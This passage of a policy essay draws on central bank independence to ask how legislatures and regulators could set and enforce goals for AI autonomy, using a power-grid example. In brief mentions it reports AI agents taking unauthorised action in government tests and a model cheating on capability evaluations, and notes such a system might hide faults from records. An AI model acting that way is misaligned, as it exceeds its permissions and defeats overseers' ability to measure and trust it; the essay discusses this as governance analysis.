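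Downey worries about how delegation affects elected politicians over time. If a legislature leaves monetary policy to experts for a generation, it has little reason to employ staff who understand the subject, and voters have little reason to elect members who care about it. When a crisis comes, the legislature may be able to do little except approve whatever the central bank proposes. The political economist Mark Blyth says more bluntly, on the website of the festival HowTheLightGetsIn, that delegating the important decisions infantilises legislatures. Members of Congress who spent 2021 asking the Federal Reserve for information fit this description. Majone mentions that legislators may delegate to escape blame for unpopular decisions, a motive that would make the problem worse.

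Reviewers have disputed Downey's conclusion. Chris Hughes, in *Banking on Democracy*, agrees that the Federal Reserve could be better governed but denies that it is fundamentally undemocratic. Dominic Pino (2025), in *Should Politicians Control the Money Supply?*, notes that every developed country has moved towards central bank independence, and thinks Downey never clearly shows why they should reverse that move.

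British history also counts against part of Downey's argument. Independence in 1997 took control of interest rates from the chancellor, not from MPs, and a legislature that wants to understand monetary policy now has better material to work with. Her claim that legislatures rarely use their power to reconsider the whole arrangement is more convincing.

### Proposed remedies

Tucker's main remedy is a narrower and more precise mandate. He wants a law that sets a goal for prices and a standard of resilience for banks, specifies when the central bank may lend to a bank in trouble, provides a way to close banks that are beyond rescue, and limits any action that resembles taxation or government spending. This would remove many of the value choices. But the limits could fail in a crisis, when they matter most. If everyone expects a central bank to break a rule in a crisis, the rule has no effect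 beforehand, and Tucker himself says central banks should not deny that they would do something if they would in fact do it. A narrow mandate also leaves the rest to governments, and many of them did not do it after 2008.

Regular renewal would answer Downey more directly, because the legislature would have to reconsider the central bank's powers on a fixed date. Van 't Klooster reports that Tucker also wants more frequent revisions, and wants central bankers to ask for them. Canada's government and central bank already renew their agreement on the inflation target every five years.

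Periodic renewal has gone wrong in the United States. Congress gave the First Bank of the United States a twenty-year charter, and in 1811 it refused to renew it, by a single vote in each chamber. War with Britain began the next year, the government struggled to borrow, and Congress had to create the Second Bank in 1816. The regional Reserve Banks also began with twenty-year charters in 1913, but Congress made them permanent in 1927. A safer design would keep the existing mandate in force until the legislature agreed on a new one. Politicians would still have to debate the mandate, but a deadlock would not abolish the central bank.

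Citizens' panels could bring in people who are neither economists nor politicians. The Bank of England already runs panels around the country to hear how people are coping, but these panels have no formal part in its decisions. A panel chosen by lot could instead advise Parliament on the kind of question Stiglitz raised, such as how many jobs are worth risking to bring inflation down a year sooner.

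Majone's doubts about participation apply here, because he expects debate to fail on redistributive issues like this one. The Irish experience is more encouraging. In 2017 an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended that Ireland liberalise its abortion law, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the following year. The assembly's advice carried weight partly because everyone else could then vote. A panel on interest rates would likewise need an elected body to accept or reject its proposals.

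The risk of closer parliamentary direction depends on what MPs decide. If they could order a rate cut next month, Britain would risk repeating what happened in Turkey and under Nixon. A vote on the Bank's remit would be much less dangerous. Perhaps once every five years, well away from an election, Parliament could approve the inflation target and say how quickly the Bank should normally return inflation to it, while the committee would still decide each rate.

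Such a vote would take the largest value choices away from officials and give MPs a reason to learn the subject. It would slightly weaken the Bank's credibility, since lenders might worry before each vote that the target would rise. But the chancellor can already change the target every year without a vote, so fixing it for five years would make the British promise firmer than it is now.

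## What a legislated goal for AI autonomy would have to specify

Anyone can use the monthly inflation figures to check whether the Bank of England is meeting its 2% target. A legislature that asked experts to approve steps toward AI autonomy would also need to set a goal that outsiders could check. "Keep AI safe" is too vague. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, finds at least four meanings of "AI safety" in use, from making AI systems pursue the goals people intended to designing the institutions that govern AI development.

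### Candidates for the goal

The table applies four kinds of goal to the AI system in the electricity control room.

| Kind of goal | Version for the grid | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Broad duty | The system must not create an unacceptable risk to the power supply | What counts as acceptable |
| Capability threshold | Extra safeguards apply once a system can break into the control room's network in a test | How likely harm is, and what the system may do without asking |
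| Required reliability | The average customer loses power for no more than an hour a year | Rare disasters, which hardly affect the average until they happen |
| Ceiling on the probability of severe harm | Fewer than one severe failure, such as a regional blackout, per 1,000 years of operation | How anyone would know |

A broad duty is the easiest to pass, because legislators who disagree about how much risk is acceptable can all vote for it. But it leaves the choice of goal to the experts, much as the Federal Reserve can choose between jobs and prices because its mandate doesn't rank them.

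AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Sixteen developers signed commitments on these thresholds at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises the wording that followed, such as "meaningful uplift", which refers to real help to someone making a biological weapon. The phrase describes the right concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

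Thresholds also differ between companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares two models from April 2026 that attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI put it in its "High" risk category and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

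A shared threshold would remove that inconsistency, but it wouldn't determine how much autonomy an approving body should allow. A grid operator could insist on approving every order from a very capable system and let a simpler one switch street lights by itself.

Older industries set limits on risk directly, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The hundredfold gap between the two British figures leaves room for judgement, as does New Zealand's 1–3% range for inflation.

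Anterola and colleagues prefer to combine probability and severity in one figure, expected harm:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

For cyberattacks, N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that each succeeds, and h is the damage from a success. The same calculation works for the grid. If the system gives 10,000 orders a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout that costs £1 billion, the expected harm is £10 million a year. A thousand small power cuts costing £10,000 each also add up to £10 million, but many people would mind them less than a 1% annual chance of a £1 billion blackout. A legislature that shared this preference would need to set a separate ceiling for blackouts.

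The formula's results are only as reliable as its inputs. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that the world loses about $500 billion a year without AI, with a likely range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that offering the most advanced models to the public adds about $68 billion to these losses. But many of the inputs are their own illustrative assumptions, and they claim strongly only that the figure exceeds $1 billion. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support any number.

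California and New York have legislated part of a numerical goal. Their laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition sets a threshold for harm but no maximum probability, which an approving body would also need.

A risk goal also needs a fixed baseline. Many AI companies report marginal risk, the extra risk compared with some alternative, but they choose different alternatives. If an approving body compared each autonomy step only with the previous one and let risk rise by 5% each time, ten steps would raise it by 63%. OpenAI avoids this problem in its biological threshold by comparing each model with the tools available in 2021. A grid law could use the control room's record from before AI was introduced there.

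The proposal that looks most like an inflation target concerns AI systems that do AI research. Anterola and colleagues would track how fast AI is improving and require safeguards when a new model breaks the trend. Outsiders could follow that rate as they follow inflation. However, fast progress is only a warning sign, and it is little help in judging whether a particular system can run a power grid.

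### The nuclear safety goals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. Its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how it came to have numerical goals, which Congress did not supply. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of public health and safety and left the agency to work out what that meant.

At first nobody could calculate the odds of a reactor accident, so engineers assumed that bad accidents would happen and designed plants to contain them. A 1975 study provided the first method for calculating those odds. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explain its safety objectives better. An advisory committee drafted trial numbers in 1980, and the NRC tested a revised version for two years from 1983. It adopted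 the final goals in August 1986.

The goals themselves are in words. Nuclear power should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. Its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. The NRC then used two numbers to judge whether plants met these goals:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
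- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

If 1 person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the first number allows the plant to add a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million.

The NRC chose 0.1% because it thought people living nearby would then have no special reason for concern. That is a judgement about how much risk people should accept, and appointed commissioners made it 32 years after Congress passed the law. Congress did not vote on the number, just as it did not vote on the Federal Reserve's 2% target.

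No instrument can measure a neighbour's risk of death, so the NRC also set limits for events at the plant. The 1986 statement proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. In 1990 the NRC added a benchmark that damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years. The staff found "large release" very hard to define. They concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health goals behind it, and the NRC let them stop work on one. A law on AI autonomy that used a term such as "severe failure" could have the same problem.

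The NRC also decided in 1990 that its risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. It uses the goals mainly to judge its own rules, which it considers strict enough if the plants that follow them generally meet the goals. An NRC staff paper notes that the 1986 statement "was not a regulation", although it influenced how the agency decided whether existing plants needed improvements. An approving body for AI could likewise check each autonomy step against detailed requirements, and use the combined record of all approved systems to judge whether those requirements were strict enough.

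Calculated risk now plays a larger part in nuclear licensing. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an optional route that took effect in April. For many kinds of accident, applicants who choose this route must use risk measures to show that their design is safe. Congress ordered the route in 2019, but the NRC still decides which measures are acceptable. For the same accidents, applicants may not rely on a single safeguard, whether equipment or a human action. A similar rule for the grid would stop an operator from arguing that its AI system is safe just because an engineer can veto the system's orders.

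The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 nuclear goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. An AI goal, however, would almost certainly have to cover systems that evade their own controls. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 19 cases in ten test runs in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

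### Three thousand years without a failure

Suppose a grid law allows fewer than one severe failure per 1,000 system-years, where a system-year is one AI system running one grid for a year. If failures happen independently at an average rate of r per system-year, the chance of seeing none in T system-years is:

P(no failures) = e^(−rT)

A clean record might just be luck. To have 95% confidence, the approving body needs a record so long that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

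e^(−T/1000) = 0.05, so T = 1000 × ln 20 ≈ 3,000

A hundred grids would need 30 years to collect 3,000 system-years. If one failure happened during that time, the requirement would rise to about 4,700 system-years.

Many good systems would fail this test. A system twice as safe as the law required would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 system-years without a failure. Even a system ten times as safe would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

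The system would also be out of date long before it passed. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and by June outside testers were publishing results for GPT-5.6 Sol. If new models arrived every six months and each had to build a new record, 6,000 grids would have to run the same model at once to collect enough evidence in time, far more than any country has.

Copies of one model are not independent either. If they share a flaw that appears only in an extreme heatwave, a thousand control rooms running smoothly through a mild summer provide no evidence about that flaw. The formula would still count each year of their operation as a thousand system-years.

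Ordinary power cuts are much quicker to measure. If a grid usually has 100 a year, the total will normally vary by chance between about 80 and 120, so a rise to 140 would stand out within a year. But an AI system could reduce ordinary power cuts by keeping overloaded lines in service instead of disconnecting them, which makes a large blackout more likely. A law whose only goal was fewer power cuts would reward this. The law would have to put avoiding large blackouts first, as the European treaty does with price stability.

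Engineers usually estimate the probability of a rare failure by multiplying the probabilities of more common ones. Proving aviation's one-in-a-billion standard by test flights would take about three billion flight-hours without such a failure, so manufacturers instead work out how often each part fails and how likely its backups are to fail too. The NRC similarly considered allowing core damage once in 10,000 reactor-years and a failure of the containment building in one of every ten such accidents, which together would allow a large release once in 100,000 reactor-years.

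For the grid, suppose the AI system gives a dangerous order once in ten years, and the engineers and protective equipment miss one dangerous order in a hundred. The result is one severe failure per 1,000 years. An approving body could estimate both figures from simulations and a few years of operation on many grids. But multiplying them underestimates the risk if the engineers' record comes from calm days and the system makes its worst mistakes in storms, when the engineers are busiest. Simulations can cover thousands of years in a weekend, but they include only the kinds of trouble that their designers thought of.

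### What testers could measure in 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR gave three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimates differ because the model sometimes cheated, and METR counted those attempts in different ways. Counting them as successes gives a higher estimate than counting them as failures.

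The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If statisticians disagreed that much about inflation, Britain's figure for September 2026 could have been anywhere from 3.5% to 84%.

Even an exact time horizon would be of limited use to an approving body, because a model that completes half of all two-day tasks might fail at one in ten short control-room tasks, or at one in a million. The cheating is more informative, because a system that looks for ways to satisfy its testers without doing the work might also find ways to keep faults out of the grid's records.

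Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Models outgrow the tests, results come without a margin of error, and a certificate describes a system that may have changed since. They therefore propose certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of one test result, and they want any new body to admit that its early findings are provisional.

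A good process can't replace a goal. The Bank of England followed its procedures in 2021 and still let inflation rise far above its 2% target. People could see the failure because the target was separate from the procedures.

An approving body could learn faster from near misses, such as a dangerous order that an engineer stopped in time. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of AI incident reporting rules in California and the EU, which found that neither requires near misses to be reported or provides a way to add up small related incidents or escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. A grid law would have to require near-miss reports from the start, because they would provide most of the evidence in the early years.

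### Autonomy levels and certificates

The law would also have to describe the autonomy it permits. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several published scales of autonomy, some based on the system's performance or role and others on the role left to its user. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, notes that the field has no standard way to measure autonomy. Without one, regulators may apply the same rules to very different systems.

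Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what the user does.

| Level | User's role | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The engineer plans and decides, and the system helps when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the engineer can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | The system leads and asks the engineer for advice |
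| 4 | Approver | The system asks only when it is stuck or needs approval for an important action |
| 5 | Observer | The engineer can watch the system and switch it off, but not direct it |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from the system's capabilities and tools. A program that can only use a calculator might run all day without supervision and do little harm. A permission therefore has to specify the actions it covers as well as the level of autonomy.

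Their scale doesn't fit the grid perfectly. A system that proposes orders for an engineer's approval could be at Level 1 or Level 4, depending on whether the engineer or the system does the planning. A system that acts unless an engineer objects in time falls between Level 4, where it would have to wait for approval, and Level 5, where the engineer can't stop individual orders. A law that simply permitted "Level 4" would leave operators and regulators to argue about what it covered.

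Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would give an outside body a working copy of its system and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the system acts at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own tests and, if they supported the argument, issue a certificate that capped the system's level for that design and setting. If a new model, tool or setting invalidated the certificate, the developer would have to apply again, perhaps by a faster route for minor changes.

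One proposed way to find a system's level of autonomy is to let it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a required success rate, a person gives it more help in each new round until it reaches that rate. The kind of help it needed determines its level. Someone still has to choose the required success rate, and choosing it for a power grid would be much like choosing the inflation target.

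A certificate could assure a grid operator that a system will ask before cutting power to a town, but it could not settle whether the system should run the grid at all. A legislated goal would still be needed, and certificates would help enforce it. Feng and colleagues also worry that users who approve one request after another will stop paying attention. If an engineer approves 200 orders a shift without reading them, a Level 4 system is operating at close to Level 5.

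### Permissions that are hard to take back

The Bank of England moves its policy rate in small amounts and in both directions, so it can reverse a quarter-point rise at the next meeting. A mistaken rise may still put people out of work.

An approving body could withdraw a permission by letter, but the operator might find it hard to comply. After an AI system has run the grid for five years, the operator may have let most of its engineers go, and those who remain may be out of practice. The body would then have to either keep a system it no longer trusts or return the grid to people who can't run it. An operator that foresaw this would doubt that the body would ever withdraw the permission, so it would have less reason to keep its engineers. This is the same time inconsistency problem as in the example of the town on the flood plain.

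A developer can't reverse a decision to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can copy them. Wallsten calls their spread permanent and irrevocable. A law should therefore require much stronger evidence before a developer publishes a system's weights than before it runs the same system on its own servers.

Permissions would be easier to withdraw if they expired. If a permission lasted one year unless the body renewed it, the engineers would take back control whenever the evidence was unclear or the members could not agree. A central bank's mandate should stay in force during such a deadlock, but an AI permission can safely lapse, provided people can still run the grid.

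The operator might therefore have to keep enough trained engineers to run the grid without AI, and do so on, say, one day a month. This would use up some of the savings that made the AI system attractive, but it would keep the engineers in practice and provide fresh figures on human performance to compare with the system's record.

Limits on scale reduce the harm a mistake can do. Grids keep power in reserve in case a large power station fails. If the reserve can replace more power than the AI system can switch off, one wrong order should not cause a blackout. The body could set the limit at 1% of the country's generating capacity and later raise it to 2%, which would make an increase in autonomy more like a quarter-point change in interest rates.

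Such a limit has to cover all copies of a model together, because fifty copies that each control 1% of the grid might make the same mistake at the same moment. Good results at 2% are also weak evidence that 50% would be safe, since the grid can absorb errors at 2% that would cause it to fail at 50%.

The law could add a trigger like the one for the Bank of England's open letter. If engineers had to stop more than three dangerous orders in a year, for example, the system would lose its latest permission until the body had investigated. That would give the operator a reason to hide near misses, so the count should come from automatic logs that someone else keeps.

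Legislators could vote on most of this without knowing how any particular model works. They could make avoiding blackouts the top priority, use humans' past performance as the baseline and require every permission to expire. The approving body would then decide the limits on scale, how long each permission lasts and what evidence it needs before allowing the next step.

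## Which bodies could approve autonomy steps

In late 2026, AI companies and their customers decide most autonomy steps themselves. A developer decides what its model may do without asking, and a customer such as the grid operator decides how much of that to allow. Governments intervene case by case. In June, American officials made Anthropic suspend two models and reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of another. Both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026).

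The main federal arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised internal controls and outside audits. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), notes that such promises can gradually shape what people expect of a responsible company, even one that did not sign. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and the companies agreed on 3 December that each company should hire an external auditor by 31 December and that an independent committee of its board should meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The companies therefore choose and pay their own auditors, and committees of their own boards do the final review.

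Few other countries have built a regulator for the purpose. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 bodies that help to govern general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, which include the EU but not the United States or China. Only nine are dedicated AI regulators. Most of the rest, such as ministries, financial supervisors and data protection authorities, existed before they took on AI. Eleven of the jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or something similar, but none of the institutes has enforcement powers, so the people who know how to test a model usually lack the authority to stop it.

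One advantage of using an existing regulator is that it may not need a new law. Schwab and colleagues found that guidance from financial supervisors often works without one, because banks already depend on those supervisors for their licences. An electricity regulator has similar power over a grid operator, but none over the company that trained the operator's AI model. Its rules may also cover only the failures it has always dealt with, such as power cuts, so an AI system that hid faults without causing a power cut might not break any of them.

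Most proposals for a new body are about whether a developer may release a model. An autonomy step also requires a decision about what the model may do in a particular setting, such as a power grid, so an approving body would have to deal with grid operators as well as developers. Its independence would depend on who sets its goal, who makes its decisions, who can dismiss the decision-makers and who pays them.

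### An independent commission

In 2023 two American senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed requiring AI companies to get a licence from an "independent oversight body". Industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress that year. Of all the American proposals, it came closest to the central bank model, because Congress would set the goal and commissioners whom the president could not easily dismiss would decide on licences.

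Under *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president must be able to dismiss the members of a body that grants and refuses licences, because such a body carries out a law against private companies. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) concludes that an independent commission is therefore no longer an option. Congress could still create a commission with long terms and published votes, but a company that expected to lose a vote could ask the White House to replace the commissioners first.

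Congress has two possible ways around the ruling, but neither is promising. It could give the job to the Federal Reserve, whose protection the Court upheld, but Roberts's footnote did not extend that protection to new powers remote from monetary policy. Congress could instead create an office that only investigates and reports to it, since the Court left room for such offices. That office could publish its opinion of every autonomy step but could not refuse one. The Bank of England's governor had a similar role before 1997, when the chancellor could reject the governor's advice on interest rates.

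*Slaughter* binds only the American federal government. Britain's Parliament could create an AI commission as well protected as the Monetary Policy Committee. Britain cannot stop a Californian company from training a model, but it can decide whether that model may run British power stations, which is the decision an autonomy step requires. A country without a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) therefore has more control over how much autonomy models are given there than over their training.

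Some Americans would accept an agency under the president's control. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, able to block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart also want a new expert agency, to regulate competition and personal data as well as safety testing. They argue that rules for a few frontier developers would leave older problems with the technology industry untouched. This is a good argument for a public regulator with a broad law behind it, but it does not address the risk that a president will use the regulator to help one company or punish another.

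Under Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Federal judges serve for life, so the president could not dismiss the person making the final decision. But the president controls the Commerce Department, and no other agency could suspend a model, so a judge might never hear about a dangerous model that the White House liked.

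The draft also sets a high threshold. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that California and New York already call catastrophic. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. A grid system whose ordinary errors caused a blackout might not qualify, however large the blackout. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

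### An industry body under government supervision

The American government often leaves technical regulation to self-regulatory organizations, private industry bodies that write and enforce binding rules under the supervision of a government agency. The best known is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Another, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the electric grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

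Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI on 14 July 2026. A board of independent technical experts would oversee the review of new models, and AI companies would pay for it. Companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Once the process had been shown to work, passing it would become a condition of operating in the United States. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the tests revealed a major risk.

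Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had meanwhile helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that AI companies and Wall Street firms would together have played a larger part in setting the safety standards. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what it would test.

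The plan for a new AI regulator reached a draft executive order before it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In August Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told Trump on a call that he opposed the idea. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call* reports a different account from one person briefed on the call, who said Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to drop the plan, only to appoint people who shared his light-touch approach. Granting that request would have been enough to weaken the regulator, since Trump would not need to overrule members who already favored light regulation.

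Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk then spoke to Trump and stalled the plan. Musk had praised Hassabis's version in July. By October even Bessent was saying that AI laboratories should regulate themselves, according to Sada El-Balad's *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي : التحذيرات من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي "مبالغ فيها وغير مفيدة*. The government by then had the voluntary accord instead of the plan.

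In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Mark Thomas (2026) details how such a body could run. He wants Congress to define its scope and make membership compulsory for any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations, which only a handful of models reach. The supervising agency would control that threshold, because established companies would be tempted to set it in their own favour. He would build the supervisor from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's model-testing centre.

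The body's technical staff would write the rules, and separate enforcement staff would test models, including those a developer uses only internally. A company that disagreed with a finding could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. Thomas expects the industry to write only the minimum number of rules. The supervisor could therefore ask for a rule on a subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate.

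Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, much as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. This design avoids *Slaughter* because the president's power of dismissal covers government officials, and the governors would be directors of a private non-profit organisation.

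That independence is only partial, because a private body cannot make law by itself. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, its rules need approval from a government agency, whose head the president can dismiss. In Thomas's design, the supervising agency could also veto new governors, reject the budget and hear appeals.

Suppose the board refused to let an AI system run an American grid without human approval, and the White House wanted it to. The president could not fire the governors, but he could tell the supervisor to reverse their decision on appeal. The reversal would have to go through a formal process, and a court could review the result. The private board would therefore make interference slower and easier to see, and a central bank's defenders could promise no more than that in reply to McCallum.

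### Industry money and industry votes

A private board is more independent of the president, but the companies it regulates have more influence over it. Thomas wants the industry to respect the independent governors, so each candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. On a board with FINRA's numbers, five of the ten industry governors could block any candidate with a reputation for strictness and wait for one they liked, so they would never have to bribe or threaten an independent governor.

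Nguyen and colleagues describe a related worry about FINRA called composition drift. Public members officially outnumber industry members, but their interests change over the years, and the board's attention can drift away from the public's priorities.

Thomas replies that frontier developers will police one another, because every rule burdens some companies more than others and at least one of them will want the body to enforce it. This is plausible for a test that one company's model passes and another's fails, but less so for autonomy steps. All developers can sell more if their customers need fewer people to supervise the systems, so the industry governors would probably vote together on those steps.

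FINRA's record is also disputed. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with SEC oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that FINRA enforces nearly a century of securities law, while an AI body would have almost no federal law to enforce. Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework* (2026) likewise accepts a narrow role for self-regulation, but not as a replacement for public oversight.

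One argument for industry funding is that good testers are expensive. Thomas estimates that an AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so a staff of 200 would cost about $200 million, not counting computers. Congress does not pay civil servants such salaries. Thomas proposes a levy on companies that sell computing power, with minimum and maximum rates set by law. These companies would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI, so no single developer could threaten to withhold the money. That would make the budget almost as secure as the Federal Reserve's. But some sellers of computing power, such as Google, also build frontier models, so the regulator would still have a reason to avoid offending them.

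Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral funders could pay for defining "safe" and "tested". Outside institutions with a record of public service would do the testing. This arrangement resembles the division between goals and instruments in monetary policy, and it protects the decision that companies would most like to influence. Nguyen and colleagues also want the companies to commit several years of funding and access to their models in one agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

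### Licensed private verifiers

A government could license several private organisations to test AI systems, instead of using one industry body. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Andrew Freedman argues that *Slaughter* makes this the natural choice. He runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea. Congress or a regulator would set the acceptable level of risk, competing verifiers would measure each system against it, and the government would decide what to do about the results. A verifier would lose its licence if it stopped being independent.

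Freedman's division resembles the one in monetary policy, but central bankers set the interest rate as well as measuring the economy. His verifiers would only measure, so a minister or an agency under the president would still approve each autonomy step.

Wilf-Townsend sees a benefit in keeping verifiers at a distance from daily politics. A government might review a verifier's licence only every few years, and the law could require a formal process to end it early. If the government claimed that a model was too dangerous to release, verifiers could tell the public whether the evidence supported the claim. He does not want them to be completely independent, because he thinks an industry this important should answer to someone voters can remove.

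Several American states have begun to set up outside checks on AI developers. In July 2026 Illinois became the first to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, and Connecticut set up a pilot programme for state-approved verifiers. California will designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. But Illinois will have developers hire their own auditors, and an experiment in India suggests this is a mistake.

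In Gujarat, industrial plants that had to undergo pollution audits chose and paid the auditors themselves. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 of these plants for two years. Under the ordinary system, auditors systematically underreported pollution, often with readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

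The researchers introduced the changes together, so the effect of who paid cannot be separated from the effect of the repeated measurements. Repeated measurements would be harder to copy for AI, because two competent teams can test the same model and disagree widely, while two competent people who measure the same chimney should get similar readings. Random assignment would also help less if only three or four organisations could test a frontier model, since each would depend on the same few developers for work.

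Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and regulators relied on those ratings. Wilf-Townsend lists this among the reasons for caution, along with "safetywashing", in which a weak auditor's approval makes a developer look safer than it is.

An approving body could borrow Gujarat's remedies. The grid operator would pay into a common fund, and the body would choose the verifier, set the fee and have a second verifier repeat some of the tests. The verifiers would also need guaranteed access. Schwab and colleagues report that outside testers now depend on voluntary arrangements with developers, which often give them access for days rather than weeks.

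A reader of Freedman's article raised a harder objection: what would make a government respect a measurement it disliked? A legislature could write the consequence into the law, so that a permission lapsed automatically when a verifier found too high a rate of dangerous orders. But then the private verifier would in effect make the decision, and American courts might object to that for the same reason they object to industry rules without government approval. The law could reduce this problem by letting an agency reverse the result. That would put the president back in control, but only if the agency was willing to act openly against the evidence.

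### The European Union's AI Office

The EU's AI Office is one of only four purpose-built AI bodies with enforcement powers that Schwab and colleagues found in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Two of the others are in the United Arab Emirates, and the fourth exists only in a Kenyan bill. The European Parliament and the member states' governments set the office's task in the AI Act of 2024. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, unless the developer can show otherwise. Developers of such models must report serious incidents to the office or risk fines.

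The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and is not independent of it. Its staff are Commission employees, the Commission takes the formal decisions, and the EU budget pays for them. The treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which partly shields the office from those governments. But the same commissioners are responsible for trade and industrial policy. If the US government threatened tariffs in response to a fine on an American developer, they could delay the fine. The European Central Bank could refuse a request from the Commission to delay a decision, because the treaties protect it from instructions by EU bodies as well as by national governments.

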